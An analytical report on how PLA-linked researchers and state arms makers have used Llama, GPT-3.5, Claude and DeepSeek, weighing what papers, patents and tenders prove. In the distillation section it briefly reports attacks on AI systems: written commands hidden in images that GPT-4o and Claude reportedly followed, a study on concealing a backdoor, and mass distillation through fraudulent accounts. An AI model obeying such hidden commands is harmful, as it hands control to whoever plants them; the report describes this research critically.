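# Chinese military researchers' use of commercial and open AI models, and what it shows about military-civil fusion

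## Military-civil fusion, open-weight models and what makes a company a supplier

Researchers who work for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have built experimental systems on AI models from Chinese and American commercial companies. PLA bodies and state arms makers have also named such models in patents and purchasing documents. Officials and analysts disagree about whether a company becomes a military supplier when researchers tied to the PLA use its model.

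In ordinary usage, a supplier knowingly provides a customer with a model, a service or technical support. American law has its own tests for a "Chinese military company", which may not match ordinary usage. An army researcher's use of a company's software is therefore weak evidence that the company is a military supplier, unless it is known how the researcher obtained the software.

Many who call a Chinese AI company a military supplier cite military-civil fusion instead of tracing how the company's model reached the PLA. This Chinese state policy aims to join the civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology. If it obliges every Chinese company to share what it has with the PLA, how a particular model got there hardly matters. The argument therefore depends on what the policy requires and how well it works.

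### Fusion as policy and as practice

The policy predates the term "military-civil fusion". In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged state arms firms to make civilian goods as well, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Deng's first priority was to rebuild the civilian economy after Mao, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. President Hu Jintao introduced the term "fusion" in his 2007 report to the Communist Party's congress. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* describes the change in wording as a call for closer coordination and a more even balance between military and civilian development.

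Xi Jinping announced in March 2015 that military-civil fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to the US National Defense University's book *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*. A central commission followed in 2017, with Xi as its head. McFaul and colleagues write that the strategy's two main aims for the armed forces are to let the PLA draw on civilian technology and to open arms procurement to firms outside the old state conglomerates.

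The phrase "military-civil fusion" had featured in the premier's annual work report since 2014, but it was missing in 2020. This led Ho to ask, in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*, whether Beijing had merely gone quiet about it. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) counts at least ten mentions of fusion in the 2016 Five-Year Plan and none in the 2021 plan. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an essay in The Diplomat. Liza Tobin, a China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China that American pressure had made the phrase "radioactive". McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear why the phrase was dropped, but they see no change in Beijing's goals.

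There is good evidence that the policy continued as use of the term declined. The Communist Party's charter still lists fusion among its strategies, and provincial fusion commissions still operate, as the Diplomat essay documents. The Wire China found that at least 18 listed companies had deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion", or replaced them with asterisks, when naming a state fund that had invested in them. The *15th Five-Year Plan* of March 2026 also avoids the term, but a published translation gives the title of Chapter 56 as "Consolidation and Enhancement of the Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities". Xi had used nearly the same wording in a 2017 passage. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 paper by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites that passage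 as a statement of his hopes for fusion.

Senior American officials have described military-civil fusion as a working system of compulsory technology transfer. Vice President Mike Pence said in 2019 that all companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim in 2020, adding that refusal carried legal penalties.

Kania and Laskai found no law that explicitly requires Chinese companies to hand over technology. One version of the claim that such a law exists confused the state constitution with the Party's, which binds Party members and lists fusion as one of several strategies. A dedicated fusion law had been in draft since 2018 and was making little progress. The National Security Law obliges every enterprise to safeguard national security but does not explicitly require them to transfer technology. Participation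 was also low for a compulsory scheme. Chinese experts estimated that 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Licensing rules shut out firms with foreign investors. Companies also cooperate reluctantly. When regulators asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for user data, it eventually handed over paper printouts. Kania and Laskai concluded that fusion remained "primarily aspirational".

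They conceded, as critics of Chinese companies rightly stress, that the party-state does not need a statute to get a technology it badly wants, because it can pressure a company outside the law and the company has little recourse. Kania also took the policy seriously, and in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) told a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States.

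Figures from 2019 are now out of date. McFaul and colleagues found that by 2023 and 2024, firms with no declared state ownership were winning a substantial share of the PLA's published AI contracts. They could not say whether fusion policy was the cause, and they say the procurement reforms had "mixed success". The 2026 plan promises better "green channels" to speed civilian technology into military use. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang reads this as a sign of trouble as much as of ambition, since a working system would not need exceptional channels after a decade of reform.

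Based on the evidence here, military-civil fusion is a good reason to look for dealings between an AI company and the PLA, but it does not show that those dealings exist. It also cannot explain the American cases. Meta has no obligation to China to supply its military, yet PLA researchers were able to build on Meta's model because of the way the company releases it.

### Open and closed models, fine-tuning and distillation

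A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to text. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file. Users send requests over the internet, through the developer's service or a reseller's, and get back only the answers.

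Few military users would want a general model unmodified. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as a few thousand military questions with approved answers. This adjusts the weights to fit the new material while keeping most of the general ability that the original developer paid for. Methods that need less computing power change only a small share of the weights, so a university laboratory can use them. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model without asking its developer.

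Distillation doesn't require access to the original model's weights. An engineer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a second, usually smaller model to give similar ones. The second model picks up some of the first model's skill, so a closed model can influence a system its developer has never seen.

### Four routes to a military user

The simplest way for military researchers to obtain a model is to download it. The developer publishes the weights for everybody and does nothing for the military user in particular. It generally does not learn who has a copy, and it cannot see what people ask the model or recall the copies. A licence may forbid military use, but the developer has no way to inspect a computer inside a PLA institute. Chinese researchers built ChatBIT, a military question-answering system, on Llama in this way. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a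 study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the general risk as developers "unintentionally supporting China's military".

A military can also get a model through an integrator, a company that builds a system for a customer around a model that another company made. The Xiamen firm DataExa sells a "Tianji military large model" and counts PLA theatre commands among its clients. It has said that the platform behind Tianji integrates ChatGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, along with Meta's Llama and BLOOM, an open model from the international BigScience project. DataExa is a military supplier by any definition. Whether a model's developer also took part in the supply depends on facts that the integrator's brochure rarely contains. If the integrator only downloaded the weights, the developer may know nothing about it. If the developer sold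 the integrator a licence or sent engineers to help, and knew who the end customer was, it took part. DataExa lists Llama alongside a Chinese model, so a model's inclusion should not be taken as evidence that its developer consented.

Closed models reach the military mainly through their outputs. A researcher opens an account, or buys access from a reseller, and either uses the answers directly or saves them as training data. The developer takes part in every use, because its own computers produce each answer. It holds records of accounts and requests, and it can cut a user off. However, it often does not know who the user is, because a reseller or a false name can hide that. It still has more chance to find out than a developer that has published its weights, so its checks, and its response to anything they reveal, count for more in judging it. Once the answers have been used to train another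 model, the developer can no longer track them.

That leaves direct dealing, in which the developer contracts with a military body, installs a system, trains the staff or runs a joint laboratory. The developer knows who the customer is and chooses to serve it. Free technical help to a known PLA unit would also count. According to CNAS, Baidu's joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence conglomerate, worked on AI for command and control. A clearer commercial case is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 of the PLA contracts in CSET's collection, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. Its relationship to the speech-recognition company iFlytek is unclear, however, because iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021 to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives.

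### Who the military users are

A few institutions appear repeatedly in this research. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is the PLA's leading research body. Two of its units, the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, took part in ChatBIT, and other AMS units have filed patents on military uses of language models. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's science and engineering university, so its researchers, like those at AMS, work for the armed forces.

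The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are less clearly military. They are public universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology with deep ties to the arms industry. Two are in Beijing (Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology), two in Harbin (Harbin Engineering University and Harbin Institute of Technology), two in Nanjing (Nanjing University of Science and Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics) and one in Xi'an (Northwestern Polytechnical University). They do a great deal of weapons research but also civilian science, so a paper from one of them is not necessarily military. Among the state arms makers, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) builds military aircraft and China North Industries Group (NORINCO) builds weapons for land forces.

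"PLA-linked researcher" usually refers to authors at all these places and their co-authors elsewhere. The term covers both a serving officer and a civilian academic who once co-wrote a paper with an officer, so the researcher's employer needs to be stated each time the term is used.

### What each kind of document can prove

Nearly everything outsiders know about PLA use of AI models comes from documents that PLA institutions or their contractors published. These documents differ a good deal in what they can establish.

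A research paper lists its authors' employers, usually names the model, and describes what the authors did with it. This is decent evidence that they had the model and built something, but it is no evidence that any unit adopted the result. The authors also generally ran the tests themselves.

A patent application shows that an institution thought a design worth claiming, but the applicant need not have built it, and applicants tend to name many models. Haver summarises an AMS application from September 2024 that refers to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Claude, as well as Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. DeepMind never released those three to the public, so the applicants almost certainly did not run them. The OpenAI logo appears repeatedly in the diagrams of an NUDT application, but Haver could not tell whether the inventors had used any OpenAI tool.

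In a tender, a military body specifies what it wants to buy, sometimes down to the model, but the wording can be ambiguous. In August 2024 a research institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC asked for a tool with functions "based on an OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. That may be right, but other developers, including DeepSeek, built their services to accept requests in OpenAI's format, and engineers use the phrase loosely for a connection that works with many models.

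An award notice names the winner and often the price, but it tends to carry less technical detail than the tender, so the two are most useful together. In November 2024, for example, a body that was probably part of the PLA invited bids for a generative AI system to give early warning of infectious disease, and the December results ranked the Beijing firm Zhongke Wenge first. Together, such documents show that a purchase is under way, but not that the system was delivered. If the winner is an integrator, the model's developer may not appear in either document.

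Proof of use in service would have to come from the user or from the developer's own records, such as an acceptance report or a credible account of a named unit working with the system. Sellers' statements are not enough. The Beijing software company TRS said in its 2024 annual report that customers for its intelligence-analysis model included NUDT and "multiple defense departments". An annual report deserves more trust than a press release, and this one is fair evidence of a sale, but it doesn't show that anyone at NUDT relies on the product.

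All of this material leaves out classified work, which can make the PLA's activity look smaller than it is, while the people who do publish have reasons to exaggerate. McFaul and colleagues think their collection of public notices almost certainly understates what the PLA buys. They add that a firm that performs well on a public contract can move on to invitation-only ones, where outsiders can no longer track it. Haver warns that those who develop or sell intelligence tools have an incentive to overstate what the tools can do and play down their faults. After reviewing PLA papers, patents, purchasing records and company literature, she still judged in June 2025 that the extent to which the PLA would build generative AI into its intelligence work "remains unclear".

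## How PLA-linked researchers used Llama, GPT-3.5 and Claude

The best-known case of PLA researchers building on an American model is ChatBIT, a question-answering system based on Meta's Llama. Pomfret and Pang reported it for Reuters on 1 November 2024 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. On the same day, Cheung (2024) described it in more detail, alongside other Chinese work on Llama, in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

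### ChatBIT

Both accounts rest on *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a seven-page article in a journal that NUDT publishes. Three of its six authors, including the first, work at Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. The institute's initials probably gave ChatBIT its name. A fourth author is at Minzu University of China, a civilian university. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, work for the PLA, at the two AMS units named earlier. The only funding listed in the journal's record is a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

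Zhang and colleagues wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material, but existing language models invented too much to be trusted with it. They therefore collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them to make ChatBIT. They hoped to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making later. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

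The researchers tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had fine-tuned from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on a measure called BLEU, and 3.21, 2.26 and 1.59 points higher on three versions of another called ROUGE. These measures compare the wording of a model's reply with the wording of an approved answer. If the approved answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres", the wrong reply "The missile has a range of 900 kilometres" matches seven of the eight words and gets 87.5 percent on the simplest form of ROUGE. The reply "It can hit targets up to 300 km away" is correct, but it matches only one word and gets 12.5 percent. Other versions of ROUGE look at pairs of words or at word order. BLEU instead measures how much of the reply's phrasing appears in the approved answer.

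Some researchers no longer use BLEU even for civilian work. In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023) left it out of their tests of AI-written descriptions of computer code because specialists regard it as deprecated. The ChatBIT comparison was also lopsided because ChatBIT had trained on military dialogues and Vicuna had not, so a gain of two or three points might reflect little more than familiarity with the vocabulary. None of the four scores counts invented facts, the problem ChatBIT's developers had set out to solve.

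Cheung relays two sample questions that bear more directly on accuracy. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese metric for evaluating weapons. But the authors picked the examples, and two answers are a very small sample. According to Cheung, AMS experts took the results as a sign that ChatBIT was ready for use in military question-answering and operational support, but the results are weak evidence for that.

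News reports made ChatBIT sound even stronger. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung makes clear that the figure refers to Vicuna, which he says only "allegedly" reached it. Chinascope's *Lianhe Zaobao* (2024), an English summary of a Singaporean newspaper's report, applied the figure to the Chinese models themselves. It was wrong even for Vicuna, whose developers had claimed 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT and had used GPT-4 as the judge. Nobody has published a comparison of ChatBIT with GPT-4.

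### Fine-tuning on a small budget

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a model with less computing power. Much of a 13-billion-parameter Llama consists of matrices, or tables of numbers, with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 26.2 million values in each matrix.

With LoRA, the engineer leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains two thin ones. At rank 8, one measures 5,120 by 8 and the other 8 by 5,120. Their product is a full-sized matrix of corrections to add to the original. The two thin matrices together hold only 81,920 values, or 0.3 percent of the original's 26.2 million. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more computation to train.

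*大模型技术的军事应用综述*, Gao's Chinese survey of military uses of large models, describes the same method, so people working in this field are familiar with it. ChatBIT may have used it, since Cheung cites the ChatBIT article in his passage on LoRA, but the article's abstract mentions only fine-tuning.

### Which Llama, and which licence

Accounts differ on which model ChatBIT was built on. In one version of the Pomfret and Pang story, it is "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023. That cannot be right, because Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Another version, summarised in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, refers only to an earlier Llama. Cheung calls the base model Llama 2, but he cites Meta's paper on the first Llama and says the model was trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That figure fits the first 13-billion-parameter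 Llama; Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion.

The Chinese abstract uses "LLaMA-13B", Meta's spelling for the first Llama model. That model is therefore the more likely base, though authors are often careless about version numbers.

Meta offered the first Llama for non-commercial research, to people who applied for it, and copies were soon circulating freely online. Llama 2 was easier to get and allowed most commercial use, but its acceptable use policy ruled out "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". News reports quoted this later policy, which was probably the wrong document if ChatBIT was built on the first Llama. However, a military intelligence tool built with two army researchers would also be hard to defend under a licence for non-commercial research. Cheung writes that Llama's licence agreements expressly forbid military use.

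The disagreement over the article's date matters less. Cheung dates it to March 2024, while Pomfret and Pang date it to June. It appeared in the year's third issue, which would be March for a monthly journal and June for one published every two months.

### Simulated jamming and simulated armies

Two studies from state arms makers came closer to combat than ChatBIT did, and both used Llama 2. In one, researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC worked on how a fighter might jam the radars tracking it. Llama 2 chose the general jamming settings, and a reinforcement-learning agent adjusted the jamming from moment to moment as the adversary manoeuvred. Such an agent learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward when it does well.

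Cheung reports that adding Llama 2 raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent in one simulation. This shows that the language model helped the agent find better tactics in that simulation. However, the researchers decide what earns a reward, so the result does not mean that 25 percent more aircraft would survive. Real radars and their operators may also behave differently.

Researchers at a NORINCO institute studied computer-generated forces, the simulated units in a military exercise or war game. These units usually follow fixed scripts, and trainees learn to predict them. The researchers proposed using models such as Llama 2 to generate more varied behaviour for each unit based on the simulated terrain and threats. Less predictable opponents would be useful to any army. Cheung describes this work as exploratory and gives no test results.

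### What the Llama papers were worth

Cheung told Reuters that the papers were the first "substantial evidence" that PLA experts were systematically studying open-weight models, especially Meta's, and trying to use them for military purposes. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what ChatBIT's makers had achieved. She called ChatBIT's 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models, Pomfret and Pang reported.

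Pineau's comparison was a little unfair. The trillions of tokens go into the original training, and fine-tuning needs far less data. Vicuna's developers used about 70,000 conversations. Pineau also had an employer to defend. But her scepticism about the results is better founded than the reason she gave for it, because the published scores measure so little. Cheung is right that the researchers were trying to adapt Llama for military use, but he goes too far in concluding that adapted Llama models "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", since his evidence consists of papers and simulations.

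Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company said it took measures to prevent misuse, but Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers".

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta thus objected to military use without its permission, and it gave the US government that permission. The timing made the announcement look like a reply to the report, although arrangements with that many contractors must have taken more than three days.

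### Training on the outputs of GPT-3.5 and Claude

The Llama studies date from 2024, before PLA bodies took up DeepSeek. Other researchers turned to closed American models. In June 2025, Haver judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had used foreign models, including closed ones, to develop intelligence tools. A year later, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and reported that military researchers were training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). Cheung, who had analysed over 60 of the papers, argued in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) that researchers were deliberately trying to copy the step-by-step reasoning of American models.

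The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that service's unit numbers begin with 96. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the unit as the employer of all six authors. They used GPT-3.5's one-sentence summaries of what pieces of code do to train a small open model, with 350 million parameters, to write such summaries itself. The summaries save programmers from having to read the code. The small model did about as well as GPT-3.5.

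According to the Reuters story in AsiaOne, the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, but the abstract by You and colleagues does not support this. It mentions no military code, and it gives the need to send code to an untrusted third party as the reason for training a local model. A unit with that concern would have had good reason not to send its own code to OpenAI.

The paper closely resembles an American one from two years earlier, in which Su and McMillan of the University of Notre Dame trained a 350-million-parameter model on GPT-3.5's code summaries for the same stated reason. The PLA unit's abstract follows theirs almost sentence by sentence, and both include the phrase "a process related to knowledge distillation". Both papers' main finding is that the small model did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision.

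In June 2023, Su and McMillan gave GPT-3.5 about 2.15 million pieces of Java code from public projects and asked for a one-sentence description of each. They then fine-tuned their small model on the replies, which took about ten hours on the largest set. In a blind comparison, programmers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries 52 percent of the time and the small model's 46 percent. Su and McMillan also published GPT-3.5's replies as a dataset, which Unit 96941 could have downloaded and used to train its model without sending OpenAI a request. Nobody has shown that it did, but the possibility weakens this case as evidence that a PLA unit had access to OpenAI's service.

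The Claude case has a weaker military connection. Researchers at North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap Anthropic model, to write artificial training examples. They trained a text classifier on these and proposed it for social media monitoring and content moderation. The university grew out of the ordnance industry and keeps close links to weapons makers, but the classifier is not a weapon or a military intelligence system, though it may well serve censorship. The paper is hard to trace because some of the source notes in Cheung seem to be in the wrong order. The note for this case cites a study of attacks on military command systems, while a text classification paper that appears to be the right one is cited for another claim.

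A third paper best fits Cheung's argument about reasoning. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They used OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to generate eight answers to each question, then corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained their own model on the resulting chains of reasoning. Cheung quotes their finding that this greatly improved performance.

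### Papers that use distillation without an American model

Distillation is a common way to shrink a model to run on modest hardware, and researchers can distil their own larger models. Several of the most clearly military papers in the 2026 reviews seem to do this. NUDT researchers shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting when its communications were cut. AMS researchers ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. AsiaOne's account names no American model in either study.

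Cheung also includes work on attacking AI systems. A group from two PLA universities and an undisclosed PLA unit distilled several models into a stand-in and practised attacks on it, but Cheung does not name the original models. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed them. The experiment used these American models to find their weaknesses, not to train a new system on their answers. Cheung presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide a model's origin, but its title and his own note on it suggest that it is about hiding a backdoor, a planted flaw that an attacker can use later.

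The count of more than 80 papers and patents is therefore weak evidence of how often military researchers have trained models on the outputs of American ones. In the publicly described cases that name an American teacher model, the products are a code summariser, a text classifier and a method for improving reasoning. The targeting systems come from the other group. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 and may understate what the PLA can do now. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the later experiments were.

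### The replies, and how the researchers got access

Anthropic told Reuters it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond. China had already rejected American complaints about distillation as AI "hegemonism" and said US firms did much the same, AsiaOne reported. In a later Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. According to the official, they also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

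Distillation is standard, and Chinese civilian laboratories do it openly. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The American objection is to distilling models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, but it is debatable whether a small code summariser competes with ChatGPT. OpenAI's current rules on national-security work apply more directly because, according to Cheung, they forbid such uses without the company's approval.

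Published accounts do not show how any of the military-linked researchers obtained the outputs. According to the online journal Just Security, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other commercial laboratories, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published anything similar about Unit 96941 or North University of China. Researchers at either institution might have used a reseller, an account registered abroad or answers that someone else had collected.

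## Chinese commercial models in PLA research and purchasing

In 2025, PLA buyers named DeepSeek more often than any other commercial AI model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of documents from the previous six months on the PLA's procurement platform that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek.

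The platform carries about 25,000 notices a day, most of them unrelated to AI, so dozens in half a year is a tiny share. A fairer comparison is with AI-related tenders alone. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) compiles more than 9,000 of these from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, or roughly 2,250 in an average six months. If the PLA published at a similar rate in 2025, DeepSeek appeared in perhaps a few percent of its AI tenders. Many of the others would have been for things like drones and face-recognition cameras, which need no language model.

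Other counts from 2025 also put DeepSeek well ahead of its rivals. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen, though it could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study. By late May, Haver had found over 150 references to DeepSeek in purchasing records of the PLA and the defence industry, significantly more than to Qwen or Zhipu's ChatGLM. Her figure includes repeated references to the same documents. The earliest reference was from February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous.

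Tenders show demand, and some led to contracts. Cheung and Lau report that private companies, rather than state-owned ones, won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA.

### Shanxi 100 Trust

One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private firm in northern China. It sells computing equipment based mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and it advertises its domestic components. It is eligible for classified projects, so it can compete with state-owned firms for military work.

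Cheung and Lau present 100 Trust as a leading winner of DeepSeek contracts but describe its defence contracts as "all for AI hardware". Those contracts were worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), and the buyers included the PLA and the state rocket and missile maker CASC. 100 Trust most likely sold them servers that could run DeepSeek, perhaps with the model already installed.

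DeepSeek need not take part in such a sale, because 100 Trust can download the weights itself. DeepSeek could have helped with the installation, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Someone did have to buy the Huawei chips in each server, though 100 Trust may have bought them through a distributor. Huawei declined to comment to Reuters on military use of its chips, and 100 Trust did not answer questions about its relationship with Huawei and the PLA.

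In February 2026 the PLA barred 100 Trust from all military procurement for a year. The ban also covers the company's legal representative and its bidding agent. The PLA Cyberspace Force's procurement department found that the company, which has 266 employees, had submitted falsified bidding materials, according to an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun for The Diplomat, carried by QOSHE as *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

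Sun takes the case as evidence that the PLA wants more military AI than its suppliers can deliver. That may be true, but he does not say what the company falsified or for which contract, and he calls such violations common. Beijing TopSec Network Security received a lifetime ban from military procurement in January 2026 after an accusation of collusive bidding on an army contract, SecurityWeek reported. Such penalties concern conduct in the bidding, so they are a reason to distrust what 100 Trust claimed about itself, but they don't show whether its servers worked. The contracts are evidence that the PLA bought these products, but there is no public account of a PLA unit using them.

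### What PLA authors praise and doubt in DeepSeek

PLA researchers like DeepSeek mainly because it is cheap to run and works on Chinese chips. According to a paper from NUDT, it used about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class models while matching their accuracy. It is one-eighth the size of GPT-4, according to another article, and small enough for platforms such as drones. Both comparisons are doubtful because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or how much energy its training used. Training energy also matters little to the PLA, because it downloads the finished model.

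The better argument for using Chinese models is that a PLA unit running DeepSeek on Huawei hardware depends on neither a foreign company's service nor chips that Washington can restrict. Cheung and Lau found that PLA authors treat this independence as a political achievement as well as a technical one.

Researchers at NUDT's College of Electronic Countermeasures have proposed using DeepSeek to combine radar, satellite and drone data into a live picture of the electromagnetic environment, so that commanders can choose countermeasures sooner. Reuters reported that Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms choose targets among small, slow aircraft. The proposal and the patent filing show interest in these uses but don't show that either has been deployed.

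Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system running on DeepSeek needed only 48 seconds to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios. They put the time for human planners at 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is hard to believe. The planners would have to assess a new scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break. Since no staff works that way, the comparison is of little use for estimating how much time the system would save.

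Experts at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy also have doubts about DeepSeek's models. They consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and prefer V3, which they describe as more compact. But V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. DeepSeek released both models with 671 billion parameters, so the experts, or Cheung and Lau in summarising them, may have confused V3 with one of DeepSeek's smaller models.

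Defence research institutes found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuated and that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Their tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Other analysts worry that openly published models are easier for an enemy to manipulate and could leak data. Even the institutions that back DeepSeek say the PLA must still confirm its advantages through its own testing.

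There is better evidence of use inside the state arms industry. In 2025 the head of the science and technology committee at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. Because he was describing his own team, his statement is decent evidence of actual use, though in a design office rather than in an aircraft.

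NORINCO's P60, a combat-support vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour, is harder to judge. The company unveiled it in February 2025 and said it was powered by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only a few weeks earlier, and language models are poorly suited to steering, so DeepSeek's technology was probably added late and for another purpose, such as interpreting orders. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its review had been built.

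### Intelligence work

In her study of military intelligence, Haver judged that the PLA "very likely rapidly adopted" DeepSeek's models in early 2025 and was "likely" using them for intelligence. She follows a standard used by American intelligence agencies, in which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" roughly 80 to 95 percent. The first judgement rests on purchasing records, which are good evidence that demand rose fast but weaker evidence of adoption, since many of the projects may still have been at the bidding stage.

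The second judgement depends on one contractor, TRS, a Beijing software company whose annual report lists NUDT and defence departments as customers. TRS said it had made a DeepSeek model the basis of its Tuotian model in April 2024. It then derived a version for open-source intelligence, which it says it supplied to those customers. TRS later used R1 for a second product, which simulates crises and wars. If its account is accurate, military institutions bought a system based on a DeepSeek model from TRS. Nothing in the account indicates that DeepSeek took part in the sale.

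Haver also looked for purchases of generative AI for intelligence in general and found three "likely" cases. Two are the infectious-disease warning system and the shipbuilding institute's document tools described earlier. In the third, from April 2025, an unnamed buyer in the PLA or the defence industry wanted a contractor to collect and translate material from news sites and social media, with a large model to answer questions about it and write reports. Of the three, only the disease-warning system had published bidding results, so the other two show only an intention to buy. Haver set aside another fifteen projects as plausible but unconfirmed because the documents gave too little detail about the models or their purpose.

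Military developers were interested in Chinese models before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024 a NORINCO research academy applied for a patent on an intelligence model based on ChatGLM. The inventors proposed to fine-tune it on material from human sources, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, technical intelligence and public sources. Military specialists would check and supplement the training examples. The model was meant to help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning collection to evaluating finished reports. The academy received the patent in May 2025, but training such a model would require large amounts of secret data that few institutions could assemble.

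### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues at CSET assembled the largest public collection of PLA award notices on AI, with 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and found that 243 were companies that declared no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts in total, and only iFlytek Digital won at least 20.

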